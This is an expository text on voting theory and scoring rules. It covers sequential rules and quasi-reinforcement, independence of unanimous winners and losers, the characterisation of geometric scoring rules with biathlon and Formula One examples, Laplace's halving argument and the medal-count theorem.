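Ties cause another difficulty, because a sequential rule follows every way of breaking a tie and can return several rankings. If a single voter has the ballot a, b, c, the instant run-off finds b and c tied on zero first places and returns both a, b, c and a, c, b. If a second group has three ballots a, b, c, two ballots b, c, a, and two ballots c, a, b, the run-off returns a, b, c and c, a, b. The only ranking it returns for both groups is a, b, c, so reinforcement for whole rankings requires it to return that one alone when the groups are combined. But it also returns a, c, b and c, a, b.

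The run-off respects agreement between groups on whole rankings, except in some cases where both groups return tied rankings. Boehmer and colleagues originally stated that all their rules satisfy reinforcement, but Lederer proves that all of them fail it. The rules do satisfy a weaker version, quasi-reinforcement, which requires that if every ranking one group returns is also returned by the other, the combined group returns exactly the first group's rankings. This is the same as reinforcement whenever either group returns a single ranking, so the loss is small.

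Lederer then characterises four sequential rules by conditions close to Young's. Each needs anonymity, neutrality, continuity and quasi-reinforcement, plus the following:

| Rule | Independence | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Instant run-off | at the bottom | minority protection |
| Coombs' rule | at the bottom | faithfulness, suffix-stability |
| Sequential plurality | at the top | faithfulness, prefix-stability |
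| Sequential antiplurality | at the top | minority rejection |

Minority protection requires that, with k candidates, a candidate whom more than 1/k of the voters rank first must not finish last. The Kemeny rule violates this on the twelve ballots, where it puts A last even though A has five first places, more than a third of the total. Prefix-stability requires that the top part of the result remain a possible top part when voters reorder only candidates they rank below everyone in it. Minority rejection and suffix-stability are the same conditions with the ballots reversed.

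Lederer describes a large class of other methods, including the Kemeny rule, that also satisfy quasi-reinforcement and one kind of independence, so these two conditions would not be enough by themselves.

Boehmer and colleagues also measured how far the methods differ on random profiles with 100 voters and ten candidates. Whether they ranked by total score, from the top down or from the bottom up made little difference with Borda points but a lot with plurality points. In one experiment, they placed voters and candidates at random on a line and had each voter rank the candidates by distance. Sequential plurality ordered 27% of pairs differently from the Kemeny ranking, compared with 43% for both plain plurality and the instant run-off. Two random rankings would differ on 50%.

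### Candidates who come between no one

Sequential rules don't have the single table of totals that makes scoring rules easy to follow. Keeping that table means accepting that some removals will change the order of the remaining candidates. Kondratev and colleagues argue that this is less strange than it looks. Glazyrina's results helped compare the other two, because Mäkäräinen finished ahead of her all seven times and Domracheva only six. This was evidence that Mäkäräinen was slightly better, and the disqualification removed it.

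Domracheva beat Mäkäräinen in five of the seven races, so a supporter of head-to-head comparison won't be convinced. But anyone who awards points by position already accepts that it matters who finishes between two athletes. Eric Maskin's weaker version of independence also lets the result between a and b depend on how many candidates each ballot puts between them.

The argument also suggests which candidates could be removed without changing how a scoring rule ranks the rest. When c stands between a and b on a ballot, c adds a gap to the distance between them, and removing c takes that gap away. A candidate ranked last on every ballot, or first on every ballot, never stands between two others. All the others have the same record against such a candidate, so comparisons with it give no evidence about which of them is better. Whether their order survives the removal depends on how the points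 for the smaller field relate to the points for the full one.

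## What happens when a unanimous winner or a unanimous loser is removed

Gabriela Soukalová of the Czech Republic won both races of the women's individual event in the 2013/14 biathlon World Cup. Nadezhda Skardino of Belarus finished fourth in the event table with 72 points, one more than Franziska Hildebrand of Germany. Kondratev and colleagues worked out what would have happened if Soukalová had been disqualified and everyone else had moved up one place in both races.

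| Athlete | Places and points with Soukalová | Total | Places and points without her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domracheva | 6th, 2nd: 38 + 54 | 92 | 5th, 1st: 40 + 60 | 100 |
| Kuzmina | 2nd, 11th: 54 + 30 | 84 | 1st, 10th: 60 + 31 | 91 |
| Skardino | 7th, 7th: 36 + 36 | 72 | 6th, 6th: 38 + 38 | 76 |
| Hildebrand | 13th, 4th: 28 + 43 | 71 | 12th, 3rd: 29 + 48 | 77 |

Hildebrand now beats Skardino by 77 to 76. Skardino gains two points in each race, while Hildebrand gains one for moving from thirteenth to twelfth and five for moving from fourth to third.

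These totals predate the disqualification of another athlete, Ekaterina Iourieva, a few months after the race. Without Iourieva, who came fourth in the first race, Skardino leads Hildebrand 74 to 72. If Soukalová is also removed, Skardino and Hildebrand both have 78, and Hildebrand moves ahead on the tie-break.

Unlike Glazyrina in the pursuit, Soukalová never finished between the two athletes who swapped places.

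### The two conditions

A unanimous winner is a candidate whom every ballot ranks first, and a unanimous loser is one whom every ballot ranks last. Independence of unanimous winners requires that a unanimous winner be alone in first place overall, and that removing that candidate from every ballot leave the order of the others unchanged. Independence of unanimous losers requires that a unanimous loser be alone in last place overall, and that removing that candidate also leave the order of the others unchanged.

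Both conditions are much weaker than independence at the top and at the bottom, which cover any overall winner or loser.

A unanimous winner can drop out for ordinary reasons. For example, friends choosing a film may all rank the same one first and find that they have all seen it.

Independence of unanimous losers prevents anyone from changing the result by adding a candidate whom every ballot ranks last. Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, point to wine rankings, the choice of arbitrators and sport as settings where someone can put a terrible option on the list. They trace the condition to a 1974 paper by Benjamin Fine and Kit Fine. Kondratev and Ianovski's version applies to methods that name only winners, and requires only that the winners stay the same when a unanimous loser is removed.

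### Trimming the list at the right end

Kondratev and colleagues proved exactly which scoring rules meet each condition. The result compares each of a rule's lists with its longest one, the list for m candidates:

- A scoring rule is independent of unanimous losers exactly when the points in its longest list strictly decrease and, for every k, the list for k candidates is linearly equivalent to the first k entries of the longest list.
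- It is independent of unanimous winners exactly when the points strictly decrease and the list for k candidates is linearly equivalent to the last k entries.

Both axioms require every gap between consecutive scores to be positive. Independence of unanimous losers also requires the gaps for k candidates to be proportional to the first k − 1 gaps of the longest list, while independence of unanimous winners requires them to be proportional to the last k − 1. For example, if the longest list is 10, 6, 3, 1, 0, its gaps are 4, 3, 2, 1. The gaps for three candidates must then be in the ratio 4 to 3 for independence of unanimous losers, as in the list 7, 3, 0, and 2 to 1 for independence of unanimous winners, as in the list 3, 1, 0.

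With these lists of scores, removing a unanimous winner or loser doesn't change the order of the other candidates. A unanimous loser is last on every ballot, so the other candidates keep their places when the loser leaves. If the shorter list gives the same points for those places, their totals don't change. When a unanimous winner leaves, every other candidate moves up one place on every ballot. Their totals stay the same if each place in the shorter list is worth what the next place down was worth before. In both cases, the shorter list only needs to be linearly equivalent to the one described, because linearly equivalent lists produce the same order.

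This explains why, in sports that drop the last number from the list when there is one fewer athlete, removing a unanimous loser cannot reverse the order of the others, but removing a unanimous winner can. The gaps in the 2013/14 biathlon list began 6, 6, 5, 3. With Soukalová in the results, the gaps between the athletes behind her began 6, 5, 3. After her removal, they would begin 6, 6, 5. The two sequences are not proportional, so some set of race results must produce a reversal.

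Dropping the first number instead would solve this problem, but the winner of a race would then earn less whenever fewer athletes started.

Biathlon's points list gives no points below fortieth place, so in a larger field a unanimous loser ties for last with any other competitor who never scored. This breaks the requirement that the loser be last alone, but it does not change anyone else's order.

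The IBU has since changed the points for the top six to 90, 75, 60, 50, 45 and 40, with no change from seventh place down, according to Focus Biathlon's *Big change in biathlon scoring* (2022). Under the new points, Hildebrand would have beaten Skardino 78 to 72 with Soukalová in the results and 89 to 80 without her.

But the same problem arises for other athletes under the new points. According to the IBU's *Rankings and Points*, which covers the 2025/26 season, the top three in a standard race now get 90, 75 and 65 points. Tenth place gets 31, and each place after that gets one point less, down to 1 for fortieth. Suppose one athlete wins two races, a comes second and 22nd, and b comes third and 11th. Then b leads a by 95 to 94, but if the winner is removed, a leads b by 110 to 106.

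### Why no other lists work

The proof that only these lists meet the conditions has two steps. The first shows that points must strictly decrease, using a single ballot, a₁, a₂, ..., a_k. Each candidate's total is then the points for its position.

Suppose the rule is independent of unanimous losers and every voter ranks the candidates a_1, …, a_k in that order. Then a_k must come last in the result, so last place must be worth less than every other place. Once a_k is removed, a_{k−1} is the unanimous loser and must come last. Removing a_k cannot change the order of the others, so a_{k−1} must already have been second to last in the full result. Repeating this argument up the ballot shows that each place must be worth more than the next. The argument for unanimous winners is the same but starts from the top.

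The second step shows that if the list for k candidates is not linearly equivalent to the first k entries of the longest list, some profile produces a reversal. In each list, let G be the difference in points between first and second place, and let H be the difference between second place and some lower place j. The lists are linearly equivalent if H/G is the same in both for every j, so if they are not equivalent, H/G must differ for at least one j.

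Now take two rivals, a and b. Candidate a is second on every ballot, while b is first on n₁ ballots and in place j on n₂ ballots. On each of the n₁ ballots b gains G on a, and on each of the n₂ ballots a gains H on b. So a's lead over b is

n₂H − n₁G,

and a is ahead exactly when H/G is greater than n₁/n₂. We choose n₁ and n₂ so that n₁/n₂ lies strictly between the values of H/G in the two lists. Then one list puts a ahead and the other puts b ahead.

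To turn this into a violation, we put the other m − k candidates at the bottom of every ballot, in the same order. The lowest is a unanimous loser, and once it is removed, the next lowest becomes one. Independence of unanimous losers therefore requires a and b to keep their order as these candidates are removed. But once only k candidates are left, the shorter list applies and reverses that order.

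Kondratev and colleagues use a profile with three times as many ballots, but the added ballots cancel out. For unanimous winners, they put the m − k extra candidates at the top of every ballot and make the comparison with the last k entries.

One of their examples shows the reversal in numbers. The rule gives Borda points plus one extra point to everyone except the last-placed candidate. The lists are 4, 3, 2, 0 for four candidates and 3, 2, 0 for three. With j as third place, H/G is 1 in the longer list and 2 in the shorter one, so n₁/n₂ can be 3/2. This gives five ballots:

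| Number of ballots | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | b, a, c, d |
| 2 | c, a, b, d |

With d included, b wins with 16 points, ahead of a with 15, c with 14 and d with none. When d is removed, a wins with 10 points, ahead of b with 9 and c with 6. The winner changes because b is now last on two ballots and loses the extra point on both, while a is still second on all five.

### Plurality and antiplurality

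With three or more candidates, neither plurality points nor antiplurality points strictly decrease from each rank to the next, so both rules violate both conditions. Some of these violations are harmless, while others destroy the result. We can see the difference by adding a candidate E at the bottom or top of every ballot in the five-ballot election from the first section, where A won under plurality and C under antiplurality.

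| Rule and position of E | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, without E | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Plurality, E last on every ballot | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality, E first on every ballot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Antiplurality, without E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | – |
| Antiplurality, E last on every ballot | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Antiplurality, E first on every ballot | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

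Under plurality, a unanimous loser has no effect on the others. The only problem is that E ties with C and D on zero points when it should be alone in last place. Plurality passes Kondratev and Ianovski's version of the condition, since a unanimous loser never affects who has the most first places.

Under plurality, a unanimous winner takes every first place and leaves the other four candidates tied on zero. If the winner, E, withdraws, A leads B by 3 to 2. An employer who ranks applicants by plurality and loses a unanimous first choice must therefore recount the ballots to find a second choice.

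Antiplurality does the opposite. A unanimous winner has no effect on the others and ties with C, because neither is ever last. A unanimous loser takes every last place, so all the others tie. Anyone who can add such a candidate to the ballot can therefore stop antiplurality from separating the others. Generalised plurality and generalised antiplurality repair the two rules with tie-breaking lists and satisfy both conditions.

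### Wasted vetoes and a lower bar

Antiplurality in effect gives each voter one veto, and every voter wastes it on E. Other methods that use vetoes have the same weakness. Kondratev and colleagues give the example of veto-rank, a method for choosing an arbitrator. The two parties to a dispute receive a list with an odd number of names. Each party strikes out just under half and ranks the rest. The person with the lowest sum of ranks among those neither party struck becomes the arbitrator.

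Suppose there are five names. One party ranks them a, b, c, d, e, and the other ranks them e, d, c, a, b. The first party strikes d and e, the second strikes a and b, and c gets the job. Now suppose the list also includes x and y, which both parties rank at the bottom in the same order. With seven names, each party has three strikes and uses two of them on x and y. The first party uses its remaining strike on e, and the second uses its on b. This leaves a, c and d, whose rank sums are 1 + 4 = 5, 3 + 3 = 6 and 4 + 2 = 6. The job goes to a, which has the lowest sum, although the second party struck a from the shorter list.

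Kondratev and Ianovski study methods that give every group of voters vetoes in proportion to its size. The candidates no group can block form the veto core. If three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them c, b, a, the two can block a and the three can block c, so only b is in the core. If every voter then ranks a new candidate d last, the two voters need two vetoes to block a, one for a and one for d, but they still have only one. The core now also contains a, so a method that picks the majority's favourite from the core switches from b to a.

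Some veto methods choose the same winner when a unanimous loser is removed. Under veto by consumption, each voter "eats" the candidate at the bottom of their ballot, all at the same speed, and moves on to the next one up when that candidate is gone. The last candidate left wins. If there is a unanimous loser, all the voters start by eating that candidate together, and the rest of the process is the same as if that candidate had never stood.

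Nanson's rule also violates independence of unanimous losers, even though it doesn't use vetoes. It removes all candidates whose Borda total is at or below the average, recounts the ballots for the rest and repeats. Adding a unanimous loser gives every other candidate one extra Borda point per ballot but raises the average by only half a point per ballot. A candidate who was just below the average can therefore survive the first round, which can change the later rounds.

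### How much choice each condition leaves

Each condition rules out very little by itself. An organiser can choose any strictly decreasing list of scores for the full field, then satisfy independence of unanimous losers by dropping the last score each time a competitor is removed, or independence of unanimous winners by dropping the first. Either way, m − 2 scores remain free. Kondratev and colleagues consider it hardly a restriction in sport to require that each place earn more than the next.

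Nor do the conditions by themselves lead to scoring rules. The Kemeny rule satisfies both, and so does a dictatorship.

For scoring rules, however, each condition also applies to groups that always finish last or first, even if no single member is a unanimous loser or winner. Suppose a dozen novices enter every race and always finish behind all the regular competitors, but in a different order each time. Under any scoring rule that is independent of unanimous losers, removing all twelve leaves the order of the regulars unchanged, because the regulars keep their places and the list of scores for the shorter race is equivalent to the top of the longer list. Similarly, under any scoring rule that is independent of unanimous winners, removing a group that always takes the top places leaves the order of the others unchanged. The order of the regulars is no longer guaranteed to stay the same if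 a novice beats one of them in even a single race.

A rule can satisfy one condition without satisfying the other. The Borda rule with an extra point for everyone but the last-placed candidate is independent of unanimous winners, because its scores for four candidates are 4, 3, 2, 0, and the last three of these are its scores for three candidates. The five ballots above show that it is not independent of unanimous losers.

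Kondratev and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, a rule whose point gaps between adjacent places are 1, 2, 3 and so on from the top down. Removing a unanimous loser drops the last gap and leaves the gaps the rule uses for the smaller field. But removing a unanimous winner from a field of four changes the gaps between the other three candidates from 2 and 3 to 1 and 2. Suppose there are eight ballots, all with w first, and five continue b, a, c while three continue c, a, b. With w included, b leads a by one point, but after w is removed, a leads b by one point.

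A list can satisfy both conditions only if dropping its first number gives the same rule as dropping its last. Borda lists meet this requirement because all their gaps are equal. The list 7, 3, 1, 0 also meets it, since dropping the last number leaves gaps of 4 and 2, dropping the first leaves gaps of 2 and 1, and both pairs have the ratio 2 to 1.

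## Why the two conditions together force geometric scores

Removing either the top or the bottom score from the list 7, 3, 1, 0 leaves equivalent lists, because each gap is twice the one below it. Kondratev and colleagues proved that a scoring rule is independent of unanimous winners and of unanimous losers exactly when each gap is p times the gap below it, where p is a positive number that stays the same for every place and every number of candidates. These rules are called geometric scoring rules because their gaps form a geometric sequence.

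### From gaps to points

Write the gaps of the longest list, from top to bottom, as g₁, g₂, ..., g_{m−1}. All of them are positive, since both conditions require strictly decreasing points. Now look at the list for one candidate fewer, which has m − 2 gaps. By the trimming result, independence of unanimous losers makes these gaps proportional to g₁, ..., g_{m−2}, and independence of unanimous winners makes them proportional to g₂, ..., g_{m−1}. So those two sequences are proportional to each other, and some positive number p satisfies

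g₁ = p·g₂, g₂ = p·g₃, ..., g_{m−2} = p·g_{m−1}.

Smaller fields add no further restriction, because any run of neighbouring gaps from such a list has the same ratio p.

To turn the gaps into points, give last place 0 and let the bottom gap be 1. The scores from the bottom up are then 0, 1, 1 + p, 1 + p + p², and so on. Each score is p times the score below it, plus 1. With k candidates, position j earns

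1 + p + p² + ... + p^{k−j−1} = (p^{k−j} − 1)/(p − 1).

At p = 1 the fraction is undefined, but the sum on the left has k − j terms, each equal to 1, which gives the Borda points.

By the same trimming result, these scores do satisfy both conditions. Adding a place at the top leaves the other scores unchanged. Adding a place at the bottom multiplies each of the other scores by p and adds 1, which gives a linearly equivalent list.

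The next table shows the points for five candidates at three values of p. For p = 1/2 it gives the points multiplied by 8, to avoid fractions.

| p | Gaps | Five candidates | Last score dropped | First score dropped | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 15, 7, 3, 1, 0 | 15, 7, 3, 1 | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 7, 3, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
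| 1/2 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 15, 14, 12, 8, 0 | 15, 14, 12, 8 | 14, 12, 8, 0 | 7, 6, 4, 0 |

In every row, both trimmed lists are linearly equivalent to the list for four candidates. For instance, at p = 2, subtracting 1 from each score in 15, 7, 3, 1 and then halving the results gives 7, 3, 1, 0. At p = 1/2, subtracting 8 from each score in 15, 14, 12, 8 gives 7, 6, 4, 0, and so does halving 14, 12, 8, 0.

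When p is above 1, the gaps widen towards the top of the list, so moving from second place to first is worth the most. When p is below 1, they widen towards the bottom, so moving out of last place is worth the most. The rule approaches the medal count as p grows and the threshold rule as p falls towards 0.

When there are many places, small changes in p have a large effect on the scores. Csató (2021), in *A comparative study of scoring systems by simulations*, lists the scores for ten places, with 1 point for tenth. First and second place earn 12.58 and 11.03 points at p = 1.05, 42.62 and 32.01 at p = 1.3, and 181.59 and 112.87 at p = 1.6. The gap between first and second is 13%, 25% and 38% of the gap between first and tenth, respectively, compared with 11% under Borda.

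For p above 1, the points can be written more simply. Multiplying the formula by p − 1 and adding 1 leaves p^{k−j}, so the list is linearly equivalent to one that starts at any positive number and divides by p at each step down. With p = 1.25 and a first score of 100, the list is 100, 80, 64, 51.2, 40.96 and so on. The winner earns 100 points however many athletes start, and an organiser can drop the last number when the field shrinks, as most already do. For p at or below 1, a list can also start from a fixed score, but the scores fall without limit and eventually become negative, so counting penalty points is easier.

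### How p changes the five-ballot election

In the election with candidates A, B, C and D, three scoring rules elected three different winners. A geometric rule has gaps p², p and 1 in this election. A's lead over B, g₁ − g₂ − g₃, becomes p² − p − 1, which is positive when p is above the golden ratio, about 1.618. B's lead over C is 2p² + p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/2. A's lead over C is 3p² − 2, which is positive when p is above √(2/3), about 0.816.

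| Value of p | Result |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | C, B, A, D |
| 0.5 to 0.816 | B, C, A, D |
| 0.816 to 1.618 | B, A, C, D |
| above 1.618 | A, B, C, D |

On these ballots, the geometric family produces every strict order that any list of points can produce. Adding a candidate E at the top of every ballot leaves each lead unchanged, and adding E at the bottom multiplies each lead by p, so the boundaries in the table don't move.

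With four candidates, one first place and one last place together score more than two second places exactly when p² > p + 1, which means p is above the golden ratio. With five candidates the threshold is about 1.839, and it rises towards 2 as the number of candidates grows.

On other profiles, some results are impossible under every geometric rule. Suppose three ballots rank four candidates b > c > d > a, c > a > b > d and d > a > b > c. Candidate a has two second places and a last, while b has a first and two thirds. If the places from first to last are worth 5, 4, 1 and 0 points, a beats b by 8 to 7. Under a geometric rule, a's score minus b's is −p² + p − 1, which is negative for every p, so b always beats a.

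The points 5, 4, 1, 0 have their largest gap in the middle. An organiser might want that, for example to reward places in the top half of the field while giving little weight to differences within it. No geometric rule can produce such scores, because its gaps always grow steadily in one direction or are all equal. An organiser who uses them has to give up at least one of the two independence conditions.

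### Three candidates decide the rest

With three candidates, the geometric points are 1 + p, 1, 0. Rescaled to run from 1 to 0, the list is (1, 1/(1 + p), 0). So a middle score s corresponds to

p = (1 − s)/s.

Every middle score s strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive p. For example, s = 1/3 gives p = 2, s = 1/2 gives p = 1, and s = 2/3 gives p = 1/2. So with three candidates, every strictly decreasing list is geometric, and the two conditions rule out only plurality and antiplurality.

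The conditions first restrict the scores at four candidates, where the two ratios between neighbouring gaps must be equal. If the points are (1, x, y, 0), then (x − y)² = y(1 − x). An organiser who gives 100 points for first place, 60 for second and 0 for last must give about 27.1 for third, which makes p about 1.22.

With three candidates, p is the number of moves from third place to second that earn a candidate as many points as one move from second to first. This value also determines the points for any larger number of candidates.

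An unrestricted scoring rule has 36 free parameters for elections with up to ten candidates. Either condition alone reduces these to eight, and both together reduce them to one. For elections with up to twenty candidates, the count falls from 171 to 18 under either condition and to one under both. Allowing an eleventh candidate adds nine free parameters to an unrestricted rule and none to a geometric one.

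### Skardino and Hildebrand under geometric points

Under the biathlon points, removing Soukalová reversed the order of Skardino, who came seventh in both races, and Hildebrand, who came thirteenth and then fourth. Under a geometric rule, their order depends only on p.

Let the gap between twelfth and thirteenth place be 1. In the first race Skardino gains the six gaps from seventh place to thirteenth, which add up to

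p⁵ + p⁴ + p³ + p² + p + 1 = (p³ + 1)(p² + p + 1).

In the second race Hildebrand gains the three gaps from fourth place to seventh, which add up to

p⁸ + p⁷ + p⁶ = p⁶(p² + p + 1).

Hildebrand is therefore ahead exactly when p⁶ > p³ + 1. This is the comparison between A and B in the five-ballot election with p³ in place of p, so the order changes when p³ is the golden ratio, at p ≈ 1.174. Skardino leads by three points under Borda and is still ahead at p = 1.1, but Hildebrand is ahead at p = 1.2.

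Removing Soukalová moves both athletes up one place in both races, so the number of places between them in each race stays the same. At any p, whoever was ahead stays ahead, and if they were tied they stay tied. Adding athletes behind them doesn't change their order either, since it multiplies both gains by the same power of p.

Someone still has to decide whether a fourth place makes up for a thirteenth. Choosing the formula before the season starts settles this, so a later doping case involving a unanimous winner can't change the answer.

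This protection depends on the removed candidate being first on every ballot or last on every ballot. Suppose three ballots rank c, a, b and two rank b, a, c, so c never comes between a and b. At p = 2 the points are 3, 1, 0, which gives c 9 points, b 6 and a 5. Without c, a beats b by 3 to 2. The order of a and b reverses because c is above both on some ballots and below both on others. Removing c from below a and b divides the gap between them by p, while removing c from above leaves it unchanged. The two removals have the same effect only at p = 1.

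### Turning the ballots upside down

Reversing every ballot and replacing p with 1/p reverses the final ranking, so each rule with p above 1 corresponds to a rule with p below 1.

With k candidates, the gaps between consecutive scores are p^{k−2}, ..., p, 1 from top to bottom. Reversing the list gives 1, p, ..., p^{k−2}, where each gap is 1/p times the one below it, so this is the list with ratio 1/p. Reversing both a ballot and the list swaps the order of any two candidates a and b but keeps the same gaps between them. Each ballot's contribution to a's lead over b therefore keeps its size and changes sign, and so does a's total lead.

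In the five-ballot election, the points at p = 2 are 7, 3, 1, 0, and the totals are 21 for A, 20 for B, 11 for C and 3 for D. On the reversed ballots at p = 1/2, the points are 7, 6, 4, 0, and the totals are 14 for A, 15 for B, 24 for C and 32 for D. Each candidate's two totals add up to 35, because the candidate's scores on each of the five ballots and its reversal add up to 7.

Choosing the best candidate at p = 2 is thus the same as choosing the worst at p = 1/2 after reversing every ballot. Any theorem about winners for p above 1 has a counterpart about losers for p below 1. Borda, at p = 1, is its own counterpart because 1 is the only positive number equal to its reciprocal.

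### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes that the voting rule is a scoring rule. The Kemeny rule is not one, yet it also satisfies both conditions, so someone who prefers it can accept everything above about adding and removing candidates without having to accept geometric scores.

Smith's theorem fills this gap if we accept its four conditions, which include reinforcement. If a method meets those conditions, treats all candidate sets of the same size alike, and satisfies both independence conditions, its points must be geometric. We don't need to assume monotonicity, because the independence conditions already force the points to fall from each place to the next.

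The theorem also depends on the conditions holding for profiles of every size. With a single ballot, any strictly decreasing lists of points satisfy both. With more ballots, fewer lists do, but some non-geometric ones still qualify. For example, a rule could assign 7.72, 3.1, 1 and 0 points with four candidates and 3.2, 1 and 0 with three. The gaps for four candidates are 4.62, 2.1 and 1, so the first is 2.2 times the second and the second is 2.1 times the third. These ratios differ, so the rule is not geometric, but it satisfies both conditions on every profile of up to 15 ballots.

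It fails with 16 ballots. Suppose every ballot ranks w first, followed by a, b, c on five ballots and c, b, a on the other eleven. With w included, b leads a by 16 points to 15.5. Without w, they tie at 16 points.

An organiser with a short season can therefore round geometric points to convenient numbers and often lose nothing. But the lists in use are usually much further from a constant ratio than this example. Csató lists Formula One's points since 2010 as 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, so the first gap is more than twice the second, and the second equals the third. In biathlon, two races were enough to produce a reversal.

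The theorem is also weaker for generalised scoring rules, which allow tie-breaking lists, because some rules outside the geometric family satisfy both conditions. Kondratev and colleagues give an example that ranks by Borda points and breaks ties as the threshold rule would, by fewest last places and then fewest second-to-last places. It satisfies both conditions because adding or removing a unanimous winner or loser changes neither the Borda ties nor how the threshold rule breaks them. By the same reasoning, a rule that scores at p = 1 and breaks ties at p = 2 would also satisfy them.

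Breaking ties by number of wins, as biathlon does, would make a geometric rule violate independence. Suppose w wins two races, a comes second and fourth, and b comes third twice. Under Borda, a and b are level on points, and neither has a win. If w is removed, they are still level on points, but a now has a win and goes ahead. Formula One avoids this problem by comparing first places, then second places, and so on, so a's second place puts a ahead of b even with w in the results.

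### Laplace's halving argument

Geometric scores are an old but little-studied idea. Kondratev and colleagues trace them to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who suggested the points 2^{k−1}, ..., 4, 2, 1, which is the rule with p = 2. Suppose a voter's support for one candidate is x. The ballot shows only that the voter supports the next candidate less, so that support could be anything below x. The average of the possible values is x/2, and repeating this step halves the score for each further candidate.

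Their source for this is a paper on elections by ballot by the historian and statesman Pierre Daunou. According to Barnett, in *The French Connection*, Daunou wrote it after Napoleon Bonaparte asked the National Institute, which had replaced the royal academies, to review its voting system. He presented the report in July 1801 and published it in 1803. He had earlier persuaded the Institute to adopt the Borda count, but by then he had serious doubts about it.

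Laplace reaches a different result in *Leçons de mathématiques données à l'École Normale en 1795*. He imagines that each voter has an urn with a huge number of balls and gives each candidate a number of balls in proportion to merit. The ballot shows only the order of these numbers. Laplace treats all combinations that fit the order as equally likely and averages over them. The averages are in the proportion k, k − 1, ..., 2, 1, which is the Borda count.

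The two arguments average differently. Suppose there are three candidates and the first gets 1,200 balls. Halving gives 600 to the second and 300 to the third, while averaging over all combinations gives about 800 and 400. A higher number for the second candidate leaves more possible numbers for the third, so it appears in more combinations and counts for more in the average. Halving instead gives every possible number for the second candidate the same weight. Neither assumption is obviously right, so the argument from ignorance does not determine a single value of p. The p = 2 proposal comes from Daunou's account, since the lecture does not contain it.

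The lecture also gives a list of scores for a different problem, in which an assembly chooses among contradictory propositions, only one of which can be true. Each voter divides a fixed number of balls among the propositions according to how probable they seem. Laplace finds that with k propositions, the last on a ballot should get 1/k, the one above it 1/k + 1/(k−1), and so on. From the top, the gaps between scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With three propositions this is the geometric rule with p = 2. With four it is no longer geometric, since the first gap is twice the second but the second is only one and a half times the third. Laplace's list is independent of unanimous losers, because removing the last proposition leaves the other gaps unchanged, but it is not independent of unanimous winners.

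Apart from Laplace's proposal, Kondratev and colleagues knew of only one earlier use of geometric points, a 2014 paper by A. J. K. Phillips that used them to approximate Formula One's scores. They also believe their theorem is the first to characterise a non-trivial family of scoring rules, whereas earlier theorems had singled out particular rules. This claim concerns families smaller than the class of all scoring rules, which Smith and Young had already characterised.

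The same reasoning seems to carry over to approval ballots, on which voters name acceptable candidates without ranking them. Suppose the weight of a vote depends on how many names are on the ballot. Removing a candidate whom every voter approves makes every ballot one name shorter, so the order of the others is guaranteed to stay the same only if the weights for shorter ballots are proportional to those for longer ones. Kondratev and colleagues remark, without giving a proof, that this again leads to geometric sequences. Special cases include ordinary approval voting, which gives all ballots equal weight, and a refinement of plurality. They say the same of a class of methods for electing committees, in which a ballot's support depends on how many of its approved candidates win seats. This class includes the rule that elects the candidates with the most approvals and a refinement of the Chamberlin–Courant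 rule, which maximizes the number of voters who approve at least one winner.

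## Generalised plurality and the majority winner

A geometric rule with a large p puts nearly all the weight on first places. With three candidates, the points, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, are (1, 1/(1 + p), 0), so a second place earns 0.1 at p = 9 and 0.01 at p = 99. As p grows, the points approach those of plurality, (1, 0, 0).

As p grows, the rankings approach the medal count rather than plurality. In the five-ballot election, plurality ties C and D, but every geometric rule puts C above D, however large p is, because all five voters do. C's lead approaches zero relative to the value of a first place but stays positive, and a ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

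### How large p has to be

With n ballots, any p of at least n gives exactly the medal count. To see why, suppose a and b have equally many first places, second places and so on down to place j − 1, and a has more jth places than b. As before, last place scores 0 and each score s_j is p times the next one down, plus 1.

The extra jth place puts a at least s_j ahead. Then b can catch up only through places below the jth. It has at most n of those, and each earns at most s_{j+1}. So a's lead is at least

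s_j − n·s_{j+1} = (p − n)·s_{j+1} + 1,

which is positive whenever p is at least n.

A much smaller p would not always reproduce the medal count. Suppose there are three candidates, a comes first on one ballot and last on the other n − 1, and b comes second on every ballot. The medal count ranks a above b because a has a first place and b has none. Under a geometric rule a has 1 + p points and b has n, so a passes b only when p exceeds n − 1. With ten ballots, p must exceed 9 for three candidates and about 9.91 for four, and this threshold approaches 10 as the number of candidates grows.

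No single p therefore reproduces the medal count for every number of ballots. Kondratev and colleagues still count it as the member of the family at p = ∞, because this only lets the organiser choose a different p when the length of the tournament changes. This matters little to a sports federation, which knows the calendar before the season starts, but a rule whose p grows with the number of ballots no longer satisfies continuity.

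The points also become absurdly large. With 20 drivers and 24 races, p = 24 would give each race winner about 7 × 10²⁴ points, so it is easier to count how often each driver finishes in each place.

### The theorem

A majority winner has more first places than all the other candidates together, so the medal count always ranks such a candidate first. The medal count also satisfies independence of unanimous winners. When a unanimous winner leaves, the other candidates' second places become first places and their third places become second places, so their ranking doesn't change. Kondratev and colleagues proved that no other generalised scoring rule has both properties.

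The proof takes the rule's lists of points one at a time. On a single ballot the top candidate is the majority winner, so no place can earn more than first place. A list that gives every place the same points does not separate any candidates and can be dropped, so in each remaining list some place z earns less than first. Suppose another place j earned as much as first, and three ballots all put b in place j, with a first on two of them and in place z on the third. Then b would have more points than a, although a is the majority winner. So first place must earn strictly more than any other.

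The lower places must all earn the same. Suppose place j earned more than place z, with both below first. Take 2t + 1 ballots. On t + 1 of them a is first and b is in place j, and on the other t, b is first and a is in place z. Then b's lead over a is

t(s_j − s_z) − (s₁ − s_j),

which is positive once t is large enough, and again the majority winner loses. The first list is therefore plurality.

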